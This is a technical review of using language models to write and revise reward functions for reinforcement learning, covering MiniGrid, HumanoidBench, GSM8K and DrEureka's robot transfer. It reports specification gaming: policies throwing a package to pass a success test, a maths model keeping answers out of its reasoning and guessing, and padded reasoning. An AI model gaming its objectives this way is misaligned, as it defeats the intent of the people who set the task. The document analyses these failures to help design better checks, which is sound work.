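The fuller prompt raised Haiku's first drafts by about 21 points on each task. Revision averaged higher in five of the six comparisons, but none of the differences was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

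This doesn't show that revision is useless, because the exact test that Wang and colleagues used could not have detected an improvement for Opus 5 on KeyCorridor, however large. Four of the ten runs improved and six stayed the same. With only four changes, all in the same direction, the lowest p-value the test can give is 2/2⁴ = 0.125, and correcting for six comparisons raises it to 0.75.

Haiku's 86.7% success rate on KeyCorridor is also unreliable. Smaller reruns of the same loop, with three to five seeds, gave 71%, 55%, 53% and 40%. The 55% rerun was the baseline for a test in which Wang and colleagues removed the environment's text descriptions of events, such as opening a door. Success rose to 87% without them, perhaps because Haiku had been tying its bonuses too closely to particular messages.

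They also compared the repair loop with a small search, in which Haiku wrote two rewards, the program kept the better one, and Haiku revised it twice using scores but no specific warnings. Both methods had the same fuller prompt, number of requests and total training. The search averaged 98.4% on DoorKey-8×8 and 61.7% on KeyCorridor, against 94.6% and 46.5% for the repair loop, but neither difference was significant. The best-supported advice is therefore to describe the interface fully and list the known mistakes in the first prompt. After that, generating a second reward and keeping the better one may help as much as diagnosing the first.

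### Whether to redraft or retrain

A training run can fail because the reward is bad or because the random seed is unlucky. To separate these causes, Wang and colleagues trained agents on four tasks, using all 25 combinations of five generated rewards and five random seeds for each task. They divided the variance in the results into a part due to the reward, a part due to the seed and a remainder.

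| Task | Reward | Seed | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey-8×8 | 96% | 0% | 4% |
| KeyCorridor | 50% | 0% | 50% |
| Reacher (arm) | 19% | 23% | 57% |
| Hopper (one-legged robot) | 7% | 30% | 63% |

The seed column counts only the effect a seed has under all five rewards alike, so seeds can still matter where it shows zero. If a seed works well with one reward and badly with another, the difference goes into the remainder. The last two columns together are therefore a better measure of how misleading a single run can be.

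On DoorKey-8×8, retraining with the same reward would give nearly the same result, so after one failure the engineer should ask for a new draft or a repair. On KeyCorridor, half the variance comes from something other than the reward, so a good reward can easily fail in a single run. Averaging four runs per reward would raise the reward's share of the variance to about 80%.

On Hopper, the rewards hardly differed in effect, so repairing or replacing them is unlikely to help much. Longer training did help. Without any added shaping, the agent's average return rose from 453 after 1,000 episodes to 882 after 1,600. The original repair loop also used 1,600 episodes, including its probes, but reached 525.

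These percentages are rough. The 95% interval for the reward's share runs from 66% to 100% on DoorKey-8×8 but from 0% to 90% on KeyCorridor. They also depend on the model that writes the rewards. Nearly all of DeepSeek V4 Pro's first drafts for DoorKey-8×8 worked, so better drafts could remove little variance. An engineer with a new task can run a smaller version of the same test by training a second agent on one failed reward with a different seed. If the result changes a lot, the first failure is not enough evidence that the reward is at fault.

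### Where diagnosis does not help

In FourRooms, where the agent has to find its way between rooms to a goal, shaping lowered the success rate. The agent succeeded 27.2% of the time without shaping, 19.9% with one generated draft, 23.3% after revision and 17.7% with a reward written by people. This may be because FourRooms has no key or locked door that could mark progress. In LavaGap, where the agent must get past lava, revision raised success from 38.2% to 54.4%, but the agent succeeded 64.4% of the time without shaping. An unshaped run is therefore worth including in any comparison.

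In MultiRoom-N6, a chain of six rooms, no method got above 0.5%. In BlockedUnlockPickup, where an object blocks the locked door, results stayed below 1%. If an agent never gets past the early obstacles, it never receives the bonuses for later ones, and the training record contains little that could guide a repair.

The warnings can also be wrong. If an agent has earned 0.5 for a key and 0.5 for a door but hasn't finished the task, it looks like a case of flooding even though it is making progress. In a three-seed test on KeyCorridor, turning off the flooding warning raised success from 71% to 100%, and Wang and colleagues suspect that false alarms had led Haiku to spoil good rewards. But success in the same test fell to 18% when they turned off the warning for stalled progress. That warning could never have fired in a 500-episode probe, so the drop was due to chance, and the rise may have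 been too.

False alarms were certain in the running and hopping tasks because these tasks have no success test. The program always recorded a success rate of zero, while the return on the running task was around 2,000, so it reported flooding in every round and Haiku kept removing terms that worked. Wang and colleagues replaced the warning with one that compares the two halves of the probe and reports a return that falls by more than 10% or changes by less than 5%. This stopped the false alarms, but the final return on the running task was 2,215, about the same as the 2,190 from a single draft.

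*MIRA* (Zhang, Xu and Sun, 2025) reports better results on MuJoCo tasks with a related loop. The system also calls a language model when training seems to be going badly, but between calls it adjusts the reward to match the task's actual outcomes.

### Splitting a long task into stages

When a task is long, a model can define each stage separately instead of writing one reward for the whole. *Progress Reward Model for Reinforcement Learning via Large Language Models* does this with a method called PRM4RL. In a single reply, GPT-4o lists the stages, writes code that identifies the current stage from the state, and writes a measure of progress within each stage. Overall progress Φ is the number of completed stages plus the completed fraction of the current one. An agent halfway through the third stage should have Φ = 2.5. The reward is

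γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + a bonus for success.

The first two terms are potential-based shaping, so mistakes in Φ can't change which policy is best. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) recommends this form for any shaping that comes from a language model, unless the designer can justify something more general. PRM4RL also adds a short description of the current stage, such as "grasp object", to the policy's input.

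The tests covered ten tasks from Meta-World and five from ManiSkill, with five seeds each. On two of the harder tasks, taking an object out of a hole and standing a peg upright, PRM4RL nearly always succeeded, while the other methods succeeded less than 15% of the time. Keeping the stage descriptions but replacing PRM4RL's reward with the benchmark's expert-written one made performance much worse, so the descriptions alone don't explain the result. No variant used the potential-based form without stages, so the tests don't show how much the stages themselves contributed.

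Another variant rewarded the agent with Φ itself at every step. The agent's total reward kept rising, but its success rate fell after an early increase, which is the pattern of reward flooding.

The paper's sample code for picking up an object and placing it at a goal shows how that could happen. Φ can approach 3 while the gripper carries the object, but on completion the code sets it to 1 instead of 4. An agent that earns Φ at every step therefore does better by holding the object just short of the goal. With the potential-based form and γ = 0.99, the agent loses about 2 points at once when it completes the task. It loses about 0.03 per step while waiting, compared with 0.01 per step after completion. Over a long enough future, the total discounted losses are equal, so the success bonus makes finishing the better choice.

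The other three stages of the sample code also contain errors:

- In the approach stage, progress stays at zero until the object moves, because the code calculates the "initial" distance from the gripper's current position.
- In the grasping stage, it measures the height of the gripper instead of the object.
- In the carrying stage, it divides by how far the object has moved from its starting point. Just after the lift, when that distance is tiny, progress becomes a large negative number.

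The carrying stage also reads the object's starting position from a field that does not appear in the prompt, the same kind of interface error that Haiku made in MiniGrid. Even with potential-based shaping, an agent learning from this code would get no reward for approaching the object and a large penalty for lifting it. The high success rates presumably come from better progress functions than this one. Plotting Φ along one successful trajectory before training would reveal all of these errors, because progress should rise from stage to stage and end at its maximum.

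## Checking that a high score means the intended behaviour

A policy that passes the success test but ignores part of the instruction is harder to notice than one that learns nothing, which the engineer can spot from its low success rate. Searching for rewards can make such policies more likely, because the search keeps whichever reward scores best on the fitness function. If that function counts a thrown box as a delivered one, a reward that trains the policy to throw boxes can win, and the engineer cannot tell from the score alone. Any gap in the fitness function therefore allows specification gaming, even when the winning reward looks sensible.

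*Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) measures success and instruction alignment separately. *Success* is the benchmark's own test of the end state. *Instruction alignment* is how far the behaviour follows the whole instruction, including how the robot should reach that state. Lee and colleagues replace the function F in the reward design problem, which scores a policy alone, with a score that depends on both the policy and the instruction. The evaluator therefore has to read the instruction and watch the robot.

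### How the Reward Design Agent works

The Reward Design Agent (RDA) uses GPT-5 both to write rewards and to judge the results:

1. GPT-5 reads the instruction, the environment's code and an image of the scene. It divides the task into subtasks, about five for a simple task and ten for a long one.
2. It writes several candidate rewards, each a weighted sum of components based on the subtasks.
3. RDA trains a policy under each candidate and records three episodes of each policy.
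4. GPT-5 looks at 20 images from an episode, along with the values of the reward components. For each subtask, it describes what the robot does and then gives a score of 1, 0.5 or 0, with reasons.
5. RDA keeps the candidate with the highest average score.
6. GPT-5 may reword one subtask. It then revises the winning reward's code to fix the problems it found, and the next round begins.

GPT-5 is prompted, as the judge, to look for unintended strategies, such as crawling instead of walking. Eureka's feedback contains only numbers, so the model that revises the reward may be unable to distinguish two policies that fail in different ways.

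Lee and colleagues compared the two methods using GPT-5, the same instructions and the same computing budget for both. They ran three five-round searches per task. To measure alignment, they had GPT-4.1 rate five videos of each final policy. It rated each video four times on a five-point scale, and they converted the ratings to a score between 0 and 1.

On 12 tabletop tasks from ManiSkill, RDA averaged 0.95 for alignment and 0.90 for success, close to Eureka's 0.87 for both. The differences were larger on four longer tasks from HumanoidBench, where a simulated humanoid has to use its whole body.

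| Task | Alignment: RDA | Eureka | Reference reward | Success: RDA | Eureka | Reference reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push an object | 0.96 | 0.79 | 0.42 | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Deliver a package | 0.67 | 0.29 | 0.04 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.00 |
| Open a door and leave | 0.17 | 0.29 | 0.17 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Basketball layup | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.33 | 0.00 |
| Average | 0.70 | 0.47 | 0.16 | 0.42 | 0.52 | 0.05 |

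In the paper's main text, the reference rewards average 0.25 for alignment and 0.08 for success, but in its per-task results they average 0.16 and 0.05.

### The package that should be pushed

The package task is the clearest example of a policy succeeding without behaving as intended. The instruction is for the humanoid to walk to the package, stand behind it, maintain contact and push it to the goal. Eureka's policy got the package there 95% of the time, but by throwing or kicking it.

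The environment's code makes it easy for the robot to pass the success test without setting the package down at the goal. The package is 80 centimetres on each side but weighs only about 2.6 kilograms. The test passes if the horizontal distance between the package and the goal is less than 10 centimetres. It ignores the package's height, its speed and what the robot's hands are doing. A package flying over the goal can therefore count as delivered, which ends the episode immediately.

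Discounting also favours speed. With the discount factor of 0.98 that Lee and colleagues used on HumanoidBench, a success bonus of 8 is worth 2.9 if the package arrives after 50 steps but only 0.14 after 200. A reward function can outweigh this difference by including rewards for steady pushing.

RDA's early policies did not follow the instruction either. In one published example, the humanoid crouched and pushed the box with its torso. GPT-5 scored the subtask of placing both hands on the box at 0.5. It concluded that the rewards for moving the box outweighed the reward for hand contact, and reworded the subtask to require both palms to stay on the box.

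It then changed the code. The revised reward gives each hand a contact score between 0 and 1, and multiplies the rewards for moving the box by the lower of the two:

reward for progress = closeness to the goal × min(left hand, right hand)

Suppose the left hand scores 0.9 and the right hand 0.1. Their average is 0.5, but the minimum is 0.1, so multiplying the reward for progress by the minimum leaves the robot with only a tenth of it. The robot therefore can't make up for a missing hand by moving the box faster.

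Alignment on this task rose from 0.30 to nearly 0.70 over five rounds. Success had already reached 1.00 by the second round, so the success score alone would have given no reason to continue the search.

The repair is also flawed, because the code for "contact" measures how close each hand is to the centre of the box's rear face and doesn't check whether the hand is touching it. A robot could hold both hands near the right place and still push with its chest. Lee and colleagues don't report that this happened, but someone who read only the component's name would not know it was possible.

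### How far to trust the alignment scores

RDA's overall lead in alignment is less certain than its lead on the package task. RDA chose its rewards using GPT-5's judgements of images, and GPT-4.1 then graded the policies from videos. Lee and colleagues used different models to reduce bias, but both come from OpenAI and may make similar mistakes. Eureka's search did not use a visual judge, so RDA had an advantage on this measure. The paper also doesn't check either model's judgements against human ratings.

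The basketball results are a good reason to want such a check, because RDA's policies received a perfect alignment score but never succeeded. GPT-4.1 was instructed to give the top rating only to videos in which the robot performs all actions and achieves all goals. Lee and colleagues write that rewards for catching the ball discouraged the robot from learning to throw it at the basket, so GPT-4.1 was probably wrong to give a perfect score.

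This one task accounts for more than half of RDA's lead in alignment on HumanoidBench. Without it, average alignment is 0.60 for RDA and 0.46 for Eureka. The task also accounts for most of Eureka's lead in success. Without it, average success is 0.58 for Eureka and 0.56 for RDA. RDA still does better on alignment, but three tasks with three searches each are not much evidence.

An ablation on the package and charger tasks suggests that visual feedback is the important part of the method. Starting each policy from the best earlier one raised Eureka's alignment only from 0.31 to 0.35. Adding the analysis of trajectories raised it to 0.82. Dividing the task into subtasks raised alignment only slightly further, to 0.84, but raised success from 0.83 to 1.00.

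### What human raters found

For *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, two of BIRD's developers watched 257 video clips of trained policies from 22 tasks without knowing which method had produced each clip. They rated every clip for *completion* (whether the robot had done the task) and most clips for *naturalness* (whether it had done the task the way they expected).

The developers then compared the completion ratings with the benchmarks' scores using a rank correlation, which is 1 if the two orders of the clips are identical and 0 if they are unrelated.

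| Benchmark | Correlation | Average benchmark score | Average human rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-World | 0.78 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| Gym MuJoCo | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| Assistax | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.45 |
| HumanoidBench | 0.26 | 0.33 | 0.10 |

The low correlations on Assistax and HumanoidBench probably have different causes. On Assistax, the raters' scores were more generous than the benchmark's. The robot arm would reach the patient and hold a plausible pose, but the camera was often too far away for the raters to see whether the tool was touching the right place, which the benchmark could measure.

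The raters judged policies on HumanoidBench much more harshly. The benchmark's reference rewards for walking and crawling combine posture, forward speed and low motor effort, and a robot can score well without walking or crawling as a person would. In nine of 67 clips, the learned policy earned more than 75% of the reward that counts as success, and the raters judged all nine unnatural.

Reinforcement learning often produces odd movements, so the developers checked whether the learning process caused them. They wrote scripts that made the humanoid hop while facing backwards or rock in place, and these movements earned comparable rewards. The problem is therefore in the reference reward, so a better search would not fix it.

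The most serious case came from a task in which the robot scratches a simulated patient's itch. One policy scored well on the reference reward but at one point pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3,000 newtons, roughly the weight of a 300-kilogram object. That much force would cause a real person severe pain. The policy scored poorly on a separate Assistax reward designed to reflect human preferences, so checking a second measure could have exposed the problem.

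The study is small, and both raters knew its purpose. Only 24 clips have completion ratings from both raters. Their ratings correlated at 0.83 for completion but 0.54 for naturalness, so they often disagreed about what looked natural. The finding about the humanoids is firmer because 70 of the 73 naturalness ratings on HumanoidBench were the lowest possible, and the raters were highly confident in all 73.

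### What a video judge can and cannot see

A video can show a robot crawling instead of walking, throwing a box, or leaning on it with its torso. Success tests often miss these faults because nobody thought to write code to detect them. A video judge is therefore most useful when a mistake is visible in the robot's posture or the order of its movements.

Force and small distances are much harder to see. ManiSkill's charger task requires the charger to be within 5 millimetres of its final position. RDA's policies received an alignment score of 1.00 on this task but had a success rate of 0.67, so GPT-4.1 must have given full marks to some policies that had not plugged the charger in.

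Models also usually see only a sample of the video's frames. RDA's judge gets 20 images from an episode that can last 500 steps on HumanoidBench, or about one image every 25 steps. A brief spike in force, or a hand slipping off the box for a moment, can fall between two images.

Giving the judge numbers as well as images helps, but these should be raw measurements, such as contact forces and speeds, which don't depend on the reward function being correct. RDA instead supplies the values of the reward components, so a component called "hand contact" that really measures distance can mislead the judge as well as the policy.

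The BIRD paper also reports that a model judge may be least accurate on the best policies. For human raters, the average gap between the completion rating and the benchmark score was about 0.23 on a scale from 0 to 1, regardless of how well the policy had done. For Claude Opus 5, the gap nearly doubled to about 0.42 on high-scoring policies. Errors in the benchmarks may explain some of this, since the comparison treats their scores as correct. But if the judge can't distinguish good policies from very good ones, a search that relies on it will stop improving.

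A person also has to check the videos. In BIRD's study, the model judge scored clips in which the camera angle hid the outcome. People noticed this and re-rendered them. They also found inaccurate task descriptions, which would have misled any judge.

### Adding human feedback

Eureka's developers tried replacing the reward reflection with human feedback on a task where a simulated humanoid had to learn to run. A person watched each policy and wrote down what GPT-4 should change. Twenty other people then compared a video of the resulting policy with one of a policy trained on Eureka's best ordinary reward. A large majority preferred the policy trained with human feedback, which ran more slowly but had a safer and more stable gait. The fitness function measured speed, so a search that relied on it would have rejected the policy most people preferred.

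Written feedback becomes impractical if a person has to watch every policy in a large search. In *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo*, Michel Ma, Subramanian and colleagues (2025) therefore showed a person only the best policy from each round. They worked with the racing game Gran Turismo 7, where the goal might be to win races while showing good sportsmanship. People can recognise sportsmanship, but a fitness function for it is hard to write.

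In each round, GPT-4o writes candidate reward functions, and the system trains a policy under each of the most promising ones. GPT-4.1 then compares the policies in pairs, using videos and data from the race. A statistical model turns these comparisons into a ranking, and a person writes comments on the top-ranked policy. GPT-4o uses the comments to write the next set of reward functions.

The system also saves GPT-4.1's choices and uses them to screen later candidates before training. It calculates each new reward's average per step on the saved trajectories, and counts how often the reward agrees with GPT-4.1 about which of two trajectories is better:

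agreement score = (2 × number of agreements − number of comparisons) / number of comparisons

Scores range from −1 (no agreement) to 1 (full agreement), so a reward that agrees on 8 of 10 comparisons scores 0.6. Unlike CARD, the system works without information on which trajectories succeeded. It also doesn't discount the rewards, so it avoids CARD's bias towards short trajectories.

Screening matters here because training is slow. A full training run for GT Sophy, Sony's expert-designed racing agent that can beat top human players, takes about ten days on one A100 processor and a dozen PlayStation 4 consoles. The researchers trained each policy for only a fifth as long during the search. They report that the system produced agents competitive with GT Sophy and new driving behaviours requested in text.

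The main experiments covered one car on one track, and one of the researchers wrote all the human feedback. The method also depends on the hypothesis that current models can tell good behaviour from bad as well as people can. BIRD's results suggest that this ability varies between tasks. If GPT-4.1 wrongly rejects a policy, the person never sees it, and the mistaken choice stays in the data used to screen later rewards. Showing the person one or two rejected policies in each round would make such mistakes easier to catch.

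### Choosing and grading on the same test

Even when the fitness function measures the right thing, the winning candidate's score usually overstates its performance, because picking the highest score favours candidates that got lucky. The usual remedy is to choose the winner with one set of tests and score it with another.

*Enhanced LLM Reasoning by Optimizing Reward Functions with Search-Driven Reinforcement Learning* uses the same test questions to choose rewards and to report results. One language model wrote 50 rewards over five rounds for training a smaller one to solve school mathematics problems. After each training run, the system tested the smaller model on the 1,319 questions in the test set of GSM8K, a standard collection of such problems. It ranked the rewards by their results and showed the ranking to the larger model before the next round. The researchers then tried seven combinations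 of the best rewards and reported the results on the same 1,319 questions.

The best combination answered 66.0% of the questions correctly, compared with 43.8% for a model trained with only the three basic rewards that every run included. A rough calculation shows how much of this gap could be luck. With 1,319 questions and a true accuracy of about 65%, the standard error is about 1.3 percentage points. If 50 models were equally good and their errors were independent, the highest-scoring one would appear about 3 points better than it was. Scores also varied between training runs, from 62.7% to 66.0% across three runs with the best combination.

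Selection could therefore explain a few points of the 22-point gain, but not all of it. It could explain the trained model's 2.6-point lead over the best existing model in the comparison. The published confidence interval, from 63.5% to 68.6%, doesn't account for selection. The larger model saw only scores, not the test questions, which limits the leak. Setting aside 1,000 of the 7,473 training questions for choosing rewards would have prevented the leak.

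The tests exposed some rewards that backfired. One reward, meant to stop the model from copying the answer, penalised it if the correct answer appeared anywhere in its reasoning. The model learned to keep the correct number out of its reasoning and then guess, and its accuracy fell to 5.5%.

The researchers also checked the best single reward for an obvious loophole. The reward gave the most points for reasoning with at least three lines, whatever they contained, so a model could earn these points with filler. Correct answers averaged 6.5 lines, compared with 5.5 for incorrect ones, and more of their lines contained arithmetic, which makes simple padding less likely. A comparison with a model trained without the reward would be a better test, because it would show whether the reward caused the extra lines.

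In robotics, the equivalent of a separate test set is a set of starting positions, objects and random seeds that the search has not used. Testing on these can reveal a candidate that scored well by chance, but if the success test counts a thrown package as delivered, it will make the same mistake from every starting position. Finding that kind of error requires a different check, such as a force limit or a person watching the video.

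### A short checking procedure

An engineer can do most of the checking before and after the search, without watching every policy:

1. **Try to cheat the fitness function before the search.** List some ways to pass the success test without following the instruction, and script one or two of them. If hopping backwards scores as well as walking, fix the test first.
2. **Record what a video can't show.** Log the highest contact force, speeds and exact distances, and reject any policy that exceeds a safety limit, whatever its score.
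3. **Compare the model judge with a person.** Have both rate the same few dozen clips, including the highest-scoring policies. Check that the camera shows the part of the scene that matters.
4. **Watch the finalists.** Look at several full episodes of each, from different starting positions, and at some policies that the judge rejected.
5. **Grade the winner once on new tests.** Include at least one measure that played no part in the search. If the result leads to another round of changes, the next winner needs a new set of tests.

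Having a person review only the ratings marked as uncertain is not enough. In BIRD's study, low-confidence ratings were no further from the benchmark scores than medium-confidence ones, although the sample was too small to confirm this.

A person still has to decide which parts of the behaviour matter. HumanoidBench has no written task descriptions, so Lee and colleagues wrote the instruction to push the package themselves. Whether throwing the package is a failure depends on what is inside and who is standing nearby, and neither the benchmark nor a video judge has that information unless someone specifies it. A person also has to set the force limit for a robot that touches patients, and decide how much speed to give up for a steadier gait.

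When the raters' scores correlate poorly with the benchmark's reward, someone has to look at the clips and the code to find out why, because the correlation alone doesn't show which one to trust. On Assistax, the raters often couldn't see whether the tool was in contact, so the benchmark's measurements deserve more weight. The correlation is also low on HumanoidBench, but there the raters could see that the robot wasn't walking, so the reference reward needs to change.

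## Carrying the result over to a physical robot

Most of the results so far come from simulators, and a policy that works in a simulator can fail on a real machine. *DrEureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2024) used the original Eureka to write a reward for the Unitree Go1, a small four-legged robot that had to run at 2 metres per second. The trained policy reached 1.83 metres per second in simulation, but the real robot fell on its face at the starting line. The policy had learned to run with three feet and its hip dragging along the ground, which worked in the simulator but not on a real floor.

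### Why simulated success may not transfer

The engineer needs a high fitness score in the real world, but the search can measure fitness only in the simulator. The policy can exploit any difference between the simulator and the real world.

A simulated motor may carry out a violent sequence of commands that would overheat or damage a real one. Simulators also only approximate how surfaces grip, slide and bounce. And a simulator provides the exact location of every object, while a real robot has to estimate this from its sensors.

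Searching for reward functions can widen the gap between simulation and the physical robot. Ma and colleagues point out that a policy can often raise its simulated score by overexerting the motors or moving unnaturally. A search that ranks reward functions by that score will therefore tend to discard those with safety terms, such as a penalty for high torque.

Running the search on the robot itself would avoid these errors but take far too long. *ROOT* (Sadikoglu, Taparia and colleagues, 2026) trained each candidate reward's policy for about 98 million steps on a simulated Unitree Go2, a newer four-legged robot. At 50 steps per second, one real robot would need 23 days of nonstop running for one candidate, and about five years for the 80 candidates in a Eureka search. The robot would also fall constantly at the start of each run.

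### Language to Rewards on a real arm

The planner in Language to Rewards needs a simulated copy of the scene, so Yu and colleagues had to build one from camera data when they moved the system to a real mobile robot with an arm.

F-VLM, an image detector that can look for objects by name, first finds the object in the camera image. The system then takes the 3D points that the depth camera measured in that part of the image and discards any that probably belong to the background. It fits the smallest rectangle around the remaining points as seen from above, and uses the lowest and highest points to set the height. The resulting box represents the object in the simulator. A printed marker called an AprilTag gives the position and angle of the table.

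The planner also found quick, dexterous movements that the real arm could not carry out. Yu and colleagues therefore wrote an extra reward term that favours steady motion. With this term, the robot pushed and grasped objects. Videos of both tasks show that the approach can work on hardware, but without reported success rates, its reliability is unknown.

### How DrEureka prepares a policy for hardware

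If a safety penalty added by hand is too large compared with the rest of the reward, the robot may become overcautious and barely move. Ma and colleagues instead asked GPT-4 to include safety when it wrote the reward, so that the search could balance safety against the other terms.

They combined this with *domain randomisation*, an established technique that trains a policy in many versions of the simulator, each with slightly different physics. The floor may be slippery in one and rough in another. The policy has to move in a way that works in all of them, which makes it more likely to work on a real floor whose friction nobody has measured. Engineers usually choose the range of each physical property by hand. If the ranges are too narrow, they may not cover the real robot's conditions, and if they are too wide, the policy may learn little or move too forcefully.

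DrEureka chooses the ranges in three steps:

1. **Write a safe reward.** Eureka runs as usual, but with safety instructions in the prompt. It returns a reward and a first policy, trained without randomisation.
2. **Find out which conditions the first policy can cope with.** A program changes one physical quantity at a time, runs the policy and checks whether it still performs the task. It records the lowest and highest values that pass.
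3. **Choose the training ranges.** GPT-4 reads the recorded limits, decides which quantities to vary and picks a range for each. It does this 16 times independently, and a new policy trains under each set of ranges with the same reward.

For the running robot, the safety instructions ask for smooth leg movements within the joints' limits and a level torso about 0.34 metres above the ground. GPT-4's final reward multiplies five factors:

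R = exp(−|v − 2|) · exp(−5|h − 0.34|) · exp(−5e) · L · exp(−0.1c)

Here v is the forward speed, h is the torso's height, e measures its tilt and c is the change in the motor commands since the last step. L is 0 if any joint has passed its limit and 1 otherwise. A robot running at exactly 2 metres per second with its torso 10 centimetres too low and tilted by 20 degrees gets a reward of only 0.11 instead of 1. A robot that drags a hip therefore loses most of the reward, however fast it moves. The reward written without safety instructions had terms only for speed, smooth commands and how fast the body rotated, not for height or tilt.

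The table follows six quantities through the second and third steps. The last column is one of GPT-4's 16 answers.

| Quantity | Values tested | First policy coped with | GPT-4 chose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friction | 0 to 10 | 0 to 10 | 0.5 to 5 |
| Added mass (kg) | −10 to 10 | −5 to 5 | −2 to 2 |
| Shift in centre of mass (m) | −10 to 10 | −0.1 to 0.1 | −0.05 to 0.05 |
| Motor strength (1 = normal) | 0 to 2 | 0.5 to 2 | 0.75 to 1.75 |
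| Push (m/s) | 0 to 10 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 0.5 |
| Change in gravity (m/s²) | −10 to 10 | −1 to 1 | −0.2 to 0.2 |

The test in the second step is quick because it needs no training, but it is coarse. It never combines two changes, such as a heavy load and a slippery floor. It also accepted a friction of zero, at which no robot could run, perhaps because the simulator averages the robot's friction with the ground's.

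People wrote the task-specific safety instructions, including the torso height, although Ma and colleagues describe the whole process as free of human supervision. For other tasks, people also supplied the measured mass of a cube and a suitable scale for a torque penalty.

### Results on the running robot

Ma and colleagues tested the policies on a five-metre track and compared them with a published human design, which had its own reward and randomisation ranges. They also tested variants that kept DrEureka's reward but chose the ranges differently.

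| Reward | Randomisation | Speed (m/s) | Distance (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | Human ranges | 1.32 | 4.17 |
| Eureka, no safety instructions | None | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| DrEureka | GPT-4's ranges, best of 16 | 1.83 | 5.00 |
| DrEureka | GPT-4's ranges, average of 16 | 1.66 | 4.64 |
| DrEureka | None | 1.21 | 4.17 |
| DrEureka | Human ranges | 1.35 | 4.83 |
| DrEureka | Everything the first policy coped with | 1.43 | 4.33 |
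| DrEureka | Random choices within those limits | 0.98 | 2.81 |
| DrEureka | GPT-4's ranges, without those limits | 0.09 | 0.31 |

On average, the 16 policies were 26% faster than the human design, which is the fairest comparison. The best policy was 39% faster, but Ma and colleagues identified it by running all 16 on the robot, so its score includes some luck. They could not pick it in simulation because each policy had trained under different physics. The 34% speed advantage in their introduction was measured across several terrains. The best policy also matched or beat the human design on artificial grass, on pavement and with socks on the robot's feet.

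The physical robot ran at 1.21 metres per second when safety instructions were included, but fell over without them. The instructions slightly reduced the policy's speed in simulation, from 1.83 to 1.70 metres per second.

DrEureka's lead over the human design seems to come mainly from its randomisation ranges. With the human ranges, the robot trained on GPT-4's reward was barely faster than the one trained on the human reward (1.35 against 1.32). GPT-4 could also vary four joint properties, such as stiffness and damping, that the human design had left fixed, so part of the gain may come from having more properties to randomise.

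The limits from the second step were essential. Without them, 15 of the 16 policies moved so jerkily and dangerously that many tripped the robot's power protection, and Ma and colleagues scored all 15 as zero. Judging by the averages, the remaining policy ran at about 1.4 metres per second. Giving GPT-4 the original test values instead of these limits did no better, which is unsurprising because those values allow a centre of mass 10 metres outside the robot.

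It is less certain how much GPT-4's judgement added. Its ranges beat random choices within the same limits by a wide margin, but using the full limits gave 1.43 metres per second with a standard deviation of 0.45, a spread that includes GPT-4's average. Two numerical optimisers that searched within the limits reached 1.46 and 1.28 metres per second. They took 10 and 20 hours, compared with three for DrEureka, and had to test unfinished designs on the robot.

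The human design's task was also harder in one respect, because it trained a single policy to run at many speeds, whereas DrEureka's policies only had to run at 2 metres per second.

### Turning a cube

The second test used the LEAP hand, which has three fingers and a thumb. It had to turn a cube in its palm as far as possible in 20 seconds without vision, using only the current and recent angles of its 16 joints.

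| | Rotation (radians) | Time before dropping the cube (s) |
|---|---|---|
| Human design | 3.24 | 20.0 |
| DrEureka, best | 9.39 | 20.0 |
| DrEureka, average | 4.67 | 16.3 |

The best policy rotated the cube about one and a half turns, compared with half a turn for the human design. That is nearly three times as much, although the paper's introduction gives the figure as "nearly 300% more". The average policy also rotated the cube further than the human design did, but dropped it more often.

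The two rewards also treat speed differently. The human reward stops rising once the cube turns at 0.25 radians per second, or 5 radians in 20 seconds. Ma and colleagues write that their reward doesn't explicitly encourage faster rotation either, but the code they print does, giving 0.25 per step at 0.25 radians per second and 0.45 at 0.47 radians per second, the best policy's average. Some of the lead may therefore come from removing a cap that a person had set on purpose.

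### Walking on a yoga ball

Ma and colleagues then tried a task with no human design to copy, in which the Go1 had to balance and walk on an 86-centimetre yoga ball. Their simulator could only model the ball as rigid, but a real one is bouncy and changes shape. They asked GPT-4 to keep this difference in mind when choosing the ranges.

GPT-4's reward has one term for keeping the body high and another for keeping the feet near the top of the ball. Both use exponentials that hardly vary over the distances involved. The second term is 1.96 per step when the feet are 10 centimetres from the top and 1.88 when they are 30 centimetres away. Together, the two terms give a bonus of about 3.5 for every step on the ball, minus small penalties for large or sudden actions. This suits a task where the goal is to stay in place, though such a bonus can encourage stalling in other tasks.

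In the laboratory, the robot stayed on the ball for 15.4 seconds on average, compared with 10.7 seconds in simulation, where random pushes and unusual physics made the task harder. A person held it on a horizontal leash, which kept it in a safe area without lifting it. Outdoors, with its speed limited, it stayed on for over four minutes across grass, pavements and wooden bridges. It also recovered when someone kicked the ball, and kept balancing as the ball deflated. The outdoor runs were demonstrations, not repeated trials, so they show the policy at its best.

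### Later tests on hardware

*Text2Touch* (Field, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to write rewards for a four-fingered hand with touch sensors, which had to rotate objects about several axes with its palm facing up or down. The model could choose from more than 70 simulator variables. The researchers transferred the result to the physical hand by *distillation*, in which a policy that can use only the real robot's sensors learns to copy one trained with fuller information. The transferred policy rotated objects faster and more stably than one trained on a carefully tuned human-written reward, and the model's reward was about a tenth as long.

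Sadikoglu and colleagues used a model's comments on videos to revise rewards, and trained a policy that trots, moving diagonally opposite legs together. They compared it on a physical Go2 robot with the manufacturer's controller and a policy trained with a hand-written reward, running seven or eight trials of each. The policy trained with the generated reward had the most regular steps. It also had smoother foot contacts and less jerky joint motion than the manufacturer's controller, which kept the diagonal legs better synchronized. None of the seven measures covers speed, falls or energy use, so the result supports a claim about gait quality but not overall performance.

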